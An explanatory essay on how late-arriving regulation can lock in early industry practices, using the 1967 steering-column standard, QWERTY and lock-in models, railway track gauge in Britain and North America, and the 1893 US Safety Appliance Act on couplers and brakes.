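# How catch-up regulation has fixed early industry practices in place: railways, cars, radio, the internet and frontier AI

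## How a late law can fix an early practice in place

Catch-up regulation is law that arrives after a technology is already in wide use. By then companies have habits and engineers have written standards, and the quickest rule to draft is often one that most of the industry already meets. Some of those habits then last for decades, and it can be hard to tell whether they last on their merits or because a law keeps them in place.

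The American safety standard for steering columns is a small, exact example. In 1967 the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ruled that when a dummy torso strikes a steering column at 15 miles per hour, the force on its chest must not exceed 2,500 pounds. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) recounts that Congress had allowed very little time, so the agency rewrote a standard the government had drawn up for its own cars. All General Motors cars and some Chryslers already had columns that met it. In 1970 the agency proposed a harder test, with a faster impact and a lower force limit, but every manufacturer objected and the agency dropped the proposal. NHTSA's own review, *An Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Kahane, 1981), found the standard essentially unchanged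 since 1967. The limit in NHTSA's test procedure is still 2,500 pounds, though vehicles with air bags no longer have to meet it.

An early practice is what companies in a new industry commonly do before any law written for that industry applies. A catch-up law is the first law or regulation written for a technology that is already widely deployed. The car standards of 1967, for example, came more than half a century after cars became common. Codification turns an existing practice, or a private standard that describes it, into a legal requirement. Path dependence is the way earlier choices, including accidental ones, shape which later choices are possible or easy. Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence in which a practice persists because changing it has become too hard, even if a better one is available.

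### Why a small early lead can last

The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why keyboards use the QWERTY layout. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines as late as 1880, and designs that avoided jamming altogether were coming onto the market, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

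David's explanation centres on touch typing, which from its start in the late 1880s used the QWERTY layout of the Remington machine. The layout a typist has memorised must match the office's machine, a condition David calls technical interrelatedness. Every new QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase, and every new machine made the skill more worth learning, so the system's cost per user fell as it spread. Manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew because rearranging keys was cheap and retraining typists was difficult.

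The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled the same idea in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Puffert's survey of the field, *Path Dependence*, gives a simple version with two techniques, A and B. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order. Some prefer A and some prefer B, and at the start each buyer values their favourite two points more than the other. Each adoption of a technique raises its value to everyone by a tenth of a point, which economists call increasing returns to adoption.

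| Adoptions so far | Value to a buyer who prefers A | Value to a buyer who prefers B | What the next buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0, B 0 | A 10, B 8 | A 8, B 10 | Follows own taste |
| A 40, B 30 | A 14, B 11 | A 12, B 13 | Follows own taste |
| A 80, B 59 | A 18, B 13.9 | A 16, B 15.9 | Chooses A, whatever the taste |

While the gap is 20 or less, it rises and falls depending on who happens to buy next. Once A is 21 ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, and each of their purchases widens the gap. If the two kinds of buyer are equally common, either A or B will eventually gain a lead of that size, after about 440 purchases on average. Nothing about A or B determines which one does, and an early run of buyers who prefer A is enough to give A the lead.

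Neither technique is better in Arthur's first version, but in his second, B becomes the better one if enough people adopt it. All buyers are now alike. A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth only 4 but gains 0.3. The first buyer sensibly takes A, and so does every later one. After 90 people have bought A, it is worth 19 to the next buyer, whereas B would have been worth 31 had the same 90 chosen it. Yet a buyer who now switches alone gets 4, and about 50 people would have to take a loss before B caught up. Arthur adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily shift such an outcome.

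### How often does the worse standard win?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think the second version overlooks that people plan. If B is worth more in the long run, its owner can sell to the first 50 buyers at a loss and recover the money later. Puffert sets out their argument at length. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history matters and that people sometimes choose badly because they could not have known better. But they doubt that anyone has documented an error that the people involved could have recognised and could have fixed for less than the fix was worth. In their view, only such an error would be a market failure.

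Liebowitz and Margolis first challenged David's keyboard example. David had cited US Navy experiments that favoured the rival Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the dramatic claims for Dvorak rested on dubious tests, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at two to six percent at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it closer to ten percent. Puffert concedes that even then, they appear to be right that retraining typists would not pay for itself.

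David argues in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. This seems right, so showing that a practice is old and accidental does not show that it is bad. The 2,500-pound limit, for example, might have been about right.

To meet the objection, a case would need to show that a better alternative existed, that people at the time knew of it, and that they still did not switch. The gain from switching would also have to outweigh the full expense and difficulty, including getting everyone to move together and amending any rules that stood in the way. The case would be much stronger if people then switched quickly once an identifiable obstacle disappeared.

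Britain's coal wagons are close to a full example of a law fixing an early practice in place. Collieries owned many of the small, antiquated wagons that ran on British railways into the middle of the twentieth century, and regulation obliged the railways either to haul them at set rates or to compensate their owners. Puffert reports the historian Scott's estimate that modern wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent, but the railways could not capture enough of that saving to make scrapping the old wagons worthwhile. After the Second World War the government nationalised both railways and collieries, and the small wagons went out of use. The example is incomplete because Scott did not work out what it would have cost to change the law earlier.

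The railways of the American South may be a second case. They ran on an incompatible track width for decades, until a cartel converted 13,000 miles of track over two days in 1886. Gross (2017), in *The Ties that Bind*, takes this as evidence against the view that lock-in is rarely a market failure. The evidence is mixed, though, because freight moved from steamships to rail after the conversion, but prices did not fall and total shipments did not grow.

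Neither the coal wagons nor the southern railways operated in a pure market, which matters for any practice that a law has affected. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their conclusion to private markets and add, "In nonmarket contexts less is known." Their remedy depends on an entrepreneur who can attract the first converts with a low price, but no entrepreneur can exempt customers from a statute. A legislature, however, can order everyone to switch on the same day, which no typewriter maker could do. Codification may therefore tighten lock-in or break it, depending on what lawmakers write into the law.

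### The Collingridge dilemma

They also have to choose when to write it. The British historian of science David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to say what should change. The harms become clear only when the technology spreads and people arrange their lives and businesses around it. By then, many owners, workers and customers would lose from a change.

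*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes environmental regulation as often "stuck in catch-up mode" for this reason. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. But the article argues that experience contradicts the strongest form of the dilemma, in which adequate control is impossible. Cars did get cleaner, and because the chemistry of exhaust is familiar even when an engine is new, regulators could work out the risk without waiting for decades of use. Nuclear power and civil aviation have been successes for different reasons. Their risks are hard to calculate, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run the systems, and engineers can build in many layers of backup. Control has been harder where the danger depends on how people respond to a technology, or where its capabilities are diffuse and loosely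 defined.

David and Collingridge describe somewhat different obstacles to changing an established practice. In David's account of the QWERTY keyboard, change is hard because thousands of people would have to switch at once, even if nobody defends QWERTY. In Collingridge's, people with something to lose organise against the change. A catch-up law will usually meet both obstacles, and either can arise without regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees.

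Codifying a practice also makes it harder to change. A company can drop a practice that isn't required by law, but once it is, whoever wants a change has to persuade a regulator or a legislature and bears the burden of proof. The steering-column limit became law under a deadline, and when the agency later tried to tighten it, manufacturers replied that there was no data showing a need.

### Four routes from private rule to law

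A law can fix an early practice in place most directly by naming an industry document. Many industries have voluntary standards, technical rules that a trade or engineering body writes and its members are not legally bound to follow. The steering-column rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires manufacturers to run the test according to a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), "incorporated by reference". Those words give the SAE document the force of law. The rule names the June 1980 edition, so a later edition has no legal force until the agency amends the rule. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 204; Steering Control Rearward Displacement* (2026) cites a 1995 act that requires US federal agencies to use the technical standards of voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, and requires NHTSA to explain to Congress when it declines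 to use an available one.

Sometimes the legislature tells a new regulator to start from existing standards without naming a particular document. Congress did this with car safety in 1966. According to Bunch and Kubacki, the agency's two main sources were the government's purchasing standards and the manufacturers' own list of standards they could meet with existing technology and factories. A regulator in this position writes its own text and can in principle make it stricter than the existing standards, but with a small staff and only a few months, it usually will not.

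A licence works differently, since it settles who may operate as well as how. When a government begins to license an activity that people already carry on, it is easier to give the existing users licences for roughly what they are doing than to throw them out. Newcomers then have to fit around them, and each licence holder has a reason to fight any later reallocation. In American radio, the existing users were the stations already on the air when a federal commission took over licensing in 1927.

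The last route is a liability shield, which requires nothing of companies but protects them from lawsuits over what they already do. This removes pressure that might have changed the practice, so it continues. Section 230, the 1996 American statute on internet platforms, is the best-known example. A shield can also come with conditions, which makes it what lawyers call a safe harbour, and the conditions may describe what some companies were already doing. The practice is then legally optional, but a company that drops it loses protection from lawsuits that its competitors keep.

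How a practice entered the law affects how it can be revised later. An agency can update a reference to an engineering standard through a notice in the official gazette, but changing a liability shield that Congress wrote takes another act of Congress.

### Four questions for each case

Lock-in is easy to allege and hard to demonstrate, so the historical cases are only useful if each one faces the same questions.

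1. **What did companies do before the law?** This means the common practice, as far as the record shows it, and not the best firm's practice or the one that trade bodies advertised.
2. **What did the law do with it?** A practice counts as *kept* if the law required or protected it more or less as it stood, *altered* if it survived with a real change in its content or in who had to follow it, and *replaced* if the law imposed something else. One law can do all of these to different practices.
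3. **Would the practice have lasted without the law?** Nobody can rerun the history, so the answer rests on indirect signs, such as how far the practice had spread before anyone compelled it, or whether companies abandoned it in places where the law did not reach. If it would have lasted anyway, the law recorded the practice and did little to fix it.
4. **Has anyone revised it since?** Failed attempts count as evidence too, and so do exemptions, because a regulator can leave a rule standing and shrink the set of things it applies to. NHTSA did so in 2026 with the companion limit on how far a steering column may move backwards in a crash, which no longer applies to vehicles certified under the newer frontal-crash standard.

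## Railway track gauge in Britain and North America

Track gauge is the distance between the inside faces of a railway's two rails. Wheels set for one gauge will not run on another, so trains have to stop where two gauges meet, and everything on board has to change vehicles. Such a place is called a break of gauge. Britain had one in early 1846, at Gloucester, and the prospect of more led Parliament to pass a catch-up law that summer.

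At a break of gauge, passengers could walk across the platform to another train, though they disliked doing it at night with luggage. Goods were a bigger problem because porters had to unpack each wagon and load another, which broke soft coal and made theft easier. Cattle that had already travelled in one wagon resisted boarding a second. In the United States in the 1850s, each break delayed a through shipment by a day. American railroads later shortened the delay with steam hoists, which lifted a car off its wheels so that crews could roll wheels of the other gauge underneath, but the hoists were also expensive. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, reports that one Southern railroad spent $32,365 on its breaks of gauge in 1884, when its net income was $9,210.

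### Two engineers, two gauges

Nearly 60 percent of the world's railways now use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert 2001) traces it to a small group of lines that carried coal to the river Tyne near Newcastle, where the rails happened to be 4 feet 8 inches apart. George Stephenson, a mechanical engineer, tested early steam locomotives there in the 1810s. He kept the same gauge for the Stockton and Darlington Railway of 1825 and for the Liverpool and Manchester of 1830, the first railway designed entirely for steam, adding half an inch to give the wheel flanges more room. His son Robert later told a parliamentary commission that his father had not proposed the gauge, only "adopted" the one in local use. A rival team for the Liverpool and Manchester contract had planned a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches.

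New lines that joined the Liverpool and Manchester copied its gauge so that they could exchange traffic with it. Stephenson and his pupils took the gauge to other districts, where engineers accepted it as the best practice of the day. For a short time, well before the Gauge Act of 1846, Parliament also wrote the gauge into the Acts that authorised individual railways.

Isambard Kingdom Brunel, engineer of the Great Western Railway from London to Bristol, raised the question of gauge with his directors only after the company's Act had passed, and persuaded them to adopt 7 feet. The company's secretary, Charles Saunders, later explained that Brunel wanted more powerful engines and larger wheels, set outside the carriages to reduce friction, because he expected the public to demand much higher speeds. Brunel knew that a break of gauge would be a nuisance. In 1838 he conceded that a line running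 north from London practically could not use a different gauge, because it would depend on railways already there. But the West Country had no railways to connect with, and he thought the Great Western could be a system of its own.

### The Gauge Commission

In 1845 the promoters of a line from Oxford to Wolverhampton proposed to use Brunel's broad gauge, which would have extended it into the Midlands. Hansard's *Railways—The Broad And Narrow Gauge* records that the House of Commons responded by asking the Crown for a commission on uniformity of gauge. The Crown appointed an officer of the Royal Engineers, the Astronomer Royal and the mathematician Peter Barlow. The Spectator's *Uniformity of Gauge*, a supplement of May 1846, reprinted their report with extracts from the evidence. The commissioners counted 1,901 miles of Stephenson's gauge, then called the narrow gauge, and 274 miles of the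 broad.

Brunel asked for trials, and the narrow-gauge companies responded with their own. According to an account from the broad-gauge side in the *Great Western Star*, the narrow-gauge engine averaged about 48 miles per hour with a 50-ton train and 44 with 80 tons. On one trial run between York and Darlington, the engine left the rails at 47 miles per hour, The Spectator reported that January. The commissioners found that broad-gauge engines went faster with equal loads and generally pulled more at equal speed, and they judged the ride smoother.

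They still recommended the narrow gauge, and their reasons for preferring it on new lines went beyond the mileage. Brunel had built for large trainloads, but passengers wanted frequent trains, and traffic was heavy on only about 50 of the 245 miles that the commissioners examined. The average Great Western passenger train weighed 67 tons and carried about 47 people. The commissioners estimated that narrow-gauge carriages weighing no more than 50 tons could have done the same work. They thought smaller wagons were more convenient for goods, which mattered more to the country than express trains. The broad gauge also cost more to build, and they found no savings in running costs to offset this.

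The commissioners avoided endorsing 4 feet 8½ inches as the best width. Some engineers had told them that 5 feet would be better, and others had suggested widths up to 6 feet. The commissioners set the question aside because so much track already existed. They estimated that narrowing the broad-gauge lines would cost about £1 million. Moving all of Britain to an intermediate gauge would have cost far more and disrupted traffic everywhere. They would not make the Great Western and its allies pay the £1 million, since those companies had built with Parliament's authority, and they did not think the public should pay it either.

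Lord Hatherton told the Lords in February 1846, according to Hansard, that he had no doubt the broad gauge would have won if the mileages of the two gauges had been reversed. Sir George Clerk, vice-president of the Board of Trade, told the Commons that June that a country starting afresh would very probably choose a gauge a little wider than 4 feet 8½ inches.

### What the Gauge Act required

The Gauge Act, which became law on 18 August 1846, made it unlawful to build a passenger railway on any gauge except 4 feet 8½ inches in Great Britain and 5 feet 3 inches in Ireland (*Railway Regulation (Gauge) Act, 1846*, Irish Statute Book). A company that disobeyed owed £10 per mile for every day the line remained in place, and the government could tear up the track.

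The exemptions were wide. Companies could maintain and re-lay any existing line on its old gauge. The rule also did not apply to any railway whose own Act set a gauge, including future Acts, so a broad-gauge company could still ask Parliament for permission line by line. The Member for Montrose had complained in June that the government's plan would allow about 500 more miles of broad gauge when only 274 existed. Another section barred companies from altering the gauge of any passenger railway. Read literally, this protected broad-gauge lines from conversion as much as narrow-gauge ones. In the terms set out earlier, the Act *kept* both early practices, one as the national rule and the other as a tolerated exception.

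The broad gauge kept growing after the Act. Network Rail's *Why the end of the gauge war didn't standardise Britain's railway* (2021) gives its greatest extent as 544 track miles, about double the 1846 figure if both count miles the same way. Companies laid no more of it after about 1860. By then the Great Western had taken over many narrow-gauge routes, and it laid a third rail on its main lines so trains of either gauge could use them. From 1868 it converted its system in stages. The conversion was slower and more expensive than in America because most of the company's rails sat on lengthwise timbers buried in the ground. Workers changed the last 213 track miles over a weekend in May 1892, and the company received no compensation.

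### Nine regions in North America

North America reached the same gauge with far less legislation. Puffert (2000), in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, counts six gauges in wide use after 1830 and, by the 1860s, nine regions that each had one prevailing gauge. In 1865 a car starting from an average point could reach only about 18 percent of the continent's track without a change of gauge. By 1890 it could reach 90 percent.

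Much of the variety arose by chance. American engineers who visited the Liverpool and Manchester noted the approximate width but did not see why the exact figure mattered. New York's railroad commissioners wrote in 1832 that the wheels should be "about five feet" apart. Ohio acquired a gauge of 4 feet 10 inches because the promoters of an early line bought a New Jersey locomotive left over from a cancelled order, reportedly impressed by its whistle, and built their track to fit it. The Erie Railroad's choice of 6 feet was more deliberate. Its engineers believed in broad gauges, and its promoters hoped that a different gauge would keep traffic from moving to other lines.

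Governments set a gauge in only a few cases. President Lincoln chose 5 feet for the first transcontinental railroad, but Midwestern railways lobbied against it and Congress specified 4 feet 8½ inches. In 1851 Canadian legislators, who had followed the British dispute, imposed 5 feet 6 inches on Ontario's Great Western Railway (a separate company from Brunel's), which had planned to match its American partners. In 1865 and 1866 the company laid a third rail at 4 feet 8½ inches, and two American railroads paid a substantial share of the cost. The Grand Trunk, the other large Canadian system, converted in 1872 and 1873 because its broad gauge was driving away through traffic. Within about twenty years of the 1851 decision, cross-border trade had made the legislated gauge unworkable.

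### The South converts in two days

By the early 1880s the main holdout was the South, which used a 5-foot gauge. Two railroads linking it to the Midwest converted in 1881 and 1885, and their rivals began to lose business. A line in the middle of the region would have cut itself off from its neighbours by converting alone, so the major Southern railroads agreed to convert together. Crews started early on 31 May 1886, moved one rail three inches inward and finished about 36 hours later. The railroads chose the Pennsylvania Railroad's gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough to the standard for cars to pass freely.

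No law required the conversion. The Southern Railway and Steamship Association, a cartel that had fixed freight rates and divided traffic since 1875, organized it. Gross argues that the cartel let the railroads coordinate and gave them a reason to pay. If they had competed on price, the savings would have gone to shippers, and no railroad could have recovered its share of the cost, which totaled at least $1.2 million. This argument relies on a model, and Gross allows that the South might eventually have converted without collusion. Other regions had done so, usually when a large company bought or leased the lines on both sides of a break in gauge.

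Gross measured the effect using the cartel's traffic records for 52 routes from Northern ports to Southern cities between 1883 and 1890. Steamships never met a break of gauge, so Gross compared rail traffic with steamship traffic before and after the change. The study also compared short routes with long ones, since a fixed transfer cost matters more on a short trip. On the shortest route, about 500 miles, rail traffic rose by an estimated 50 percent and steamship traffic fell by 30 percent. The shift shrank with distance and disappeared at roughly 700 to 750 miles. Because the cartel kept its rates up, the railroads could keep the gains, and investors seem to have expected this. By the end of June 1886, shares in the Louisville and Nashville, a large line on the region's northern border, had returned 17 percentage points more than the market's performance would have suggested. The conversion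 had not raised total trade by 1890, when the records end.

### How chance picks a gauge in Puffert's model

Puffert built a computer model to see how much of this history depended on chance. It adapts Arthur's model of competing techniques to a map, where the gauges of adjoining lines matter most to each railway. The model has 256 local railways on a grid, most of them touching six others, with two possible gauges, broad and narrow, and no legislature. Companies build in random order, though a site next to existing track is ten times as likely to be built next as an isolated one.

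Each company's engineer has a random preference for one gauge, worth up to half a point. If no other railway is nearby, the company follows that preference. Otherwise, each neighbour already built adds one point to the value of its gauge, and each line in the network the company would join adds another 0.08. A single neighbour therefore outweighs the strongest preference. If a company has one neighbour of each gauge, their points cancel out, and the choice depends on the engineer's preference and the sizes of the two networks. A lead of seven lines is worth 0.56 points, enough to outweigh any preference.

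Once the map is full, a company may convert to the other gauge, but it loses 10 points by doing so. A company with equal numbers of neighbours on each gauge gains only from the difference in network size, so it converts only if the other network is more than 125 lines larger. In one run the continent filled up with a broad network of 160 lines and two narrow ones of 81 and 15. The network of 15 converted, but almost all of the 81 stayed narrow. Puffert then shifted every engineer's preference towards the narrow gauge by one ten-thousandth of a point, which was enough to make one company choose narrow instead of broad. Its line joined the two narrow networks and kept two broad ones apart, and by the end every railway on the map was narrow.

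Across 1,600 simulation runs, 79 percent ended with a single gauge, and each gauge won about equally often. In 57 percent of runs, the whole continent ended up with the gauge of the first line built. Even when three-quarters of engineers preferred narrow gauge, about 5 percent of runs settled on broad gauge.

Another experiment resembles Brunel's position. All the early companies build to one gauge, and then every later company prefers the other, giving that preference as much weight as matching five neighbours. The new gauge ends up on 57 percent of the map on average if the preference changes after 64 lines, and on 28 percent if it changes after 72.

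Puffert chose the model's weights so that companies would usually copy their neighbours' gauge, as real companies did. The model is therefore not independent evidence that they had to copy it. It also leaves out mountains, cities and trunk routes. But it shows that the lock-in in Arthur's model can also arise among railways laid out on a map, with no law involved.

### Did the Act cause the lock-in?

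Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 mostly ratified a standard that railways were already adopting. By then the narrow gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches had seven times the mileage of the broad gauge, and companies with other gauges were giving them up. The Eastern Counties Railway had changed from 5 feet to avoid a break of gauge. In The Spectator's extracts, an engineer describes the conversion of 88 miles of 5-foot line for £52,000, with the final switch made between the last train at night and the first in the morning. Nearly all the railways of continental Europe, where British law did not apply, had also chosen the narrow gauge, and Brunel himself had used it for a line in South Wales. North America ended up with the same gauge after its companies had paid for the conversions themselves.

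The Act may have had a small effect. In 1845 the broad gauge was heading for Rugby and Wolverhampton, and without the Act it might have spread further and lasted longer. But it seems unlikely that it would have overtaken a network seven times its size. The Act also left the older broad-gauge lines alone, and they disappeared for commercial reasons 46 years later.

Parliament could have ordered every railway to change to a better gauge, but it declined because of the cost. Puffert reports that most railway engineers today would prefer a somewhat wider gauge but do not think the loss is large. Australia paid much more for the lack of a common rule. In the early 1850s New South Wales switched its plans to 4 feet 8½ inches after Victoria had ordered equipment for 5 feet 3 inches, and the British colonial administration refused to intervene. Making the two gauges match would have cost £15,000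 to £20,000 in 1853, when the lines were still far from meeting, but by 1913 the estimate was £12.1 million.

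## Railway couplers and brakes in the United States

Once American railroads ran on compatible track, a freight car could cross the country, coupling to cars owned by many other companies. In the 1880s, railroads usually coupled cars with a link and pin. A brakeman stood between two cars as one rolled towards the other, guided an iron link into a slot on the approaching car and dropped a pin through it. To separate the cars, someone went back between them and pulled out a pin, sometimes while the cars were moving. Brakemen also worked along the tops of moving cars, applying the hand brake on each one. Many engines had no power brake either (McDonald 1993, *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*).

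Coupling cars crushed workers' fingers, hands and sometimes whole bodies. ORHF, a railroad history site, puts the toll for 1888 at 300 workers killed and more than 6,700 injured. The federal figures for the year to June 1891, which President Benjamin Harrison quoted to Congress, imply about 420 deaths and 9,400 injuries. According to McDonald, one trainman in nine was injured in some way in 1893 and one in 115 died, and people often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he was missing.

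### Why the railroads kept the link and pin

A better coupler had existed since 1873. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* (2006) describes how Eli Janney, a dry goods clerk in Virginia, hooked the fingers of both hands together and whittled a model of the grip. In his coupler, each car has a hinged steel knuckle, and the two knuckles close around each other when the cars meet. The Pittsburgh, Fort Wayne and Chicago Railway tested it in 1874 and fitted it to 152 passenger cars within four years, but kept links and pins on its 5,000 freight cars. Its parent, the Pennsylvania Railroad, adopted the coupler for passenger cars in 1876 but also kept links and pins on its 13,697 freight cars.

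The difference between passenger and freight cars helps explain the delay. Passenger cars rarely left their own railroad, so a company could change all of them and get the full benefit. Freight cars travelled widely over other railroads. If one company had refitted its freight cars while others did not, it would have paid for couplers that mostly had to connect with links and pins, and its brakemen would still have gone between the cars. Typists and typewriter makers were stuck with QWERTY for a similar reason.

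Railroad managers also had trouble knowing which coupler to buy. Inventors held more than 900 coupler patents by 1875 and more than 4,000 by 1887, and in 1891 the railroads reported 47 styles in use. A manager who chose early could easily end up with a type that nobody else adopted.

ORHF cites an estimate that an average large railroad spent $60,000 a year replacing lost and broken link-and-pin parts. It also tells of a manager who was praised for saving $10,000 by refusing every request for new ones, when the night crews had been stealing them from a neighbouring railroad's yard. The greatest harm was the injuries, which fell mainly on the workers. Under the common-law doctrine of assumption of risk, courts could treat an employee who knew of a danger and stayed in the job as having accepted it, which often defeated a claim for damages. Railroad lobbyists said that safety couplers and air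 brakes would cost the industry $25 million to $30 million. That is roughly $30 for each freight car in the country, and hiring new brakemen cost less.

### A standard that few companies followed

The managers who designed, bought and repaired railroad cars formed the Master Car Builders' Association in 1867. For years they raised the subject of couplers at their meetings and postponed it. In 1885 they began to test the better designs, and in 1887 they adopted the Janney type as their standard. Janney's manufacturer, McConway and Torley, waived part of the patent in 1888 so that other firms could make compatible couplers without paying a fee.

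The standard was only a recommendation. In 1888 fewer than a tenth of the nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers of any kind. This is weak evidence that the voluntary standard had failed, because the association had chosen a design only a year earlier and freight cars last a long time. The previous twenty years are more informative, because railroads knew about the injuries throughout and did very little about them.

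By the mid-1880s several states had passed railroad safety laws with conflicting requirements, and McDonald presents the association's coupler studies as partly a response to them. The state laws achieved little on their own. Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and part-time preacher who had seen a brakeman's hand crushed, campaigned for a national law, first through newspaper articles and later in Washington. Harrison took up the cause and compared the danger railroad workers faced with that faced by soldiers in wartime. McDonald says the unions strongly supported safety legislation, while Invention & Technology describes them as surprisingly passive about couplers.

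Railroad managers resisted for most of this period, mainly on grounds of cost. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022), the American Railway Association, the companies' trade body, eventually came to support a federal law because it would replace the state rules with a single one.

### What the Safety Appliance Act required

Harrison signed the Act on 2 March 1893, two days before leaving office. The Act, titled *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, has eight sections.

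Section 1 required that, from 1 January 1898, every locomotive in interstate traffic have a power brake on its driving wheels and every train have enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen. Section 3 allowed a railroad that had met this rule to refuse cars from other lines if their brakes would not work with its own. The exchange of freight cars had discouraged companies from acting first, but it now put pressure on companies that were slow to fit compatible brakes.

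Section 2 set the same deadline for couplers. Cars had to couple automatically by impact, and workers had to be able to uncouple them without going between the ends of the cars. The section did not specify a coupler design. Section 4 required handholds on the ends and sides of cars from July 1895.

Section 5 provided for a standard height on all freight cars for the drawbar, the part that carries the coupler at its outer end. Congress authorised a private body, the American Railway Association, to set the height within ninety days and to specify how far a loaded car could sag below it. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator, then had to announce the association's figure to every carrier, and could set its own only if the association failed to produce one. From July 1895, cars that did not comply could not run in interstate traffic.

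The law set a penalty of $100 per violation (section 6) and let the ICC extend the deadlines for good cause (section 7). Under section 8, a worker injured by a car that broke the rules could now seek damages even if he had known about the defect and kept working. This moved some of the cost of old equipment from brakemen to their employers.

### The drawbar height reaches the Supreme Court

The association chose 34½ inches above the rails for an empty car on standard-gauge track, and allowed a loaded car to sit up to three inches lower. The ICC adopted these figures on 6 June 1893. The limits mattered because couplers at very different heights barely grip each other. In *Southern Railway v. Crockett* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court heard that the gripping face of a freight-car knuckle measured seven to nine inches from top to bottom, so two cars at opposite ends of the permitted range would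 still overlap by at least four inches. The locomotive in that case had a drawbar 30 inches high, and cars had repeatedly come loose from it on rough track.

The Supreme Court considered the association's role in *St. Louis and Iron Mountain v. Taylor* (1908). George Taylor, a brakeman, went between two cars, one with an automatic coupler and the other with a link and pin, and died when they came together. The coupler deadline had not yet arrived, so his widow relied on the drawbar rule. The railroad argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given its lawmaking power to the association and the ICC.

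The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in a few lines, saying that *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) had already settled the point. In *Buttfield*, however, Congress had authorized a government official, the Secretary of the Treasury, to set quality standards for imported tea. The Court did not discuss how that differed from letting the railway association, a private body, choose a rule for its own members and every other railroad.

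The Court read the association's resolution as closely as it would a statute. The trial judge had told the jury that a fully loaded car must sit at exactly 31½ inches, and the railroad had presented evidence that the loaded car sat at 32½. The Court held that the instruction was wrong because the resolution allowed, but did not require, a drop of up to three inches. It also held that the Act imposed an absolute duty, so reasonable care was no defense.

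### Late compliance

By the middle of 1898, six months after the original deadline, 68 percent of cars had safety couplers. The ICC extended the deadline by two years and then by another seven months, to 1 August 1900. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* explains that the companies, hit by hard times, could not afford to take the remaining cars out of service.

Four days after the last extension ended, a Southern Pacific brakeman named Johnson had to couple a locomotive to a dining car at Promontory, Utah. The locomotive had a Janney coupler and the dining car had a Miller hook, an older automatic type. Each coupled automatically with its own kind but not with the other, so Johnson went between the locomotive and the car and lost a hand.

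A federal appeals court ruled that the railroad had complied, since both vehicles had automatic couplers. In *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* (1904), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that railroads could use any design as long as their couplers were "effectively interchangeable". Congress had already amended the Act in 1903 so that the rule applied whatever the make or type of the couplers. The statute still named no design, but railroads now had to use couplers that worked with those on other companies' cars.

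### Did the Act save lives?

The rates below are calculated from a yearly count of trainmen killed and injured while coupling and uncoupling cars, which the *Railway Age Gazette* first published in 1910 and McDonald reprints.

| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.1 | 35 |
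| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.0 | 28 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 0.6 | 11 |
| 1907 | 317,808 | 272 | 4,062 | 0.9 | 13 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.7 | 11 |

Comparing 1893 with 1908 somewhat overstates the Act's effect. The largest one-year fall came in 1894, before any of the Act's equipment rules took effect. Some railroads may have started refitting early, but the country was also in a depression, and the companies employed 11 percent fewer trainmen, who presumably coupled fewer cars.

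The change around the final deadline is better evidence. Between 1899 and 1901 injuries fell by more than half while the number of trainmen rose by 17 percent. Nothing except the couplers seems likely to have caused such a quick drop. Deaths fell much less, and by 1907 the death rate had risen back to its 1897 level. Part of that rise may reflect better reporting, since railroads had to report accidents from 1901. According to the *Railway Age Gazette*, better reporting also hid some of the improvement.

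Even without the Act, some railroads would surely have continued to convert to the couplers, because the trade association had chosen a design and its maker had given up part of the patent. It seems much less likely that the railroads would all have converted on a common timetable.

### Europe's screw couplings

Europe never had an equivalent of the 1893 Act, and workers still couple most of its freight wagons by hand, standing between the buffers to tighten a screw coupling and join the brake hoses. Railway News' *DAC4EU Consortium Completes EUR 30M DAC Project in Germany* (2026) dates the method to the late nineteenth century and estimates that it takes two to five minutes per wagon. The comparison with America is imperfect, because European wagons cross between national railways and for most of this time no single legislature could have ordered them all to change. It still suggests that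 manual coupling can survive for a very long time when nobody sets a deadline for ending it.

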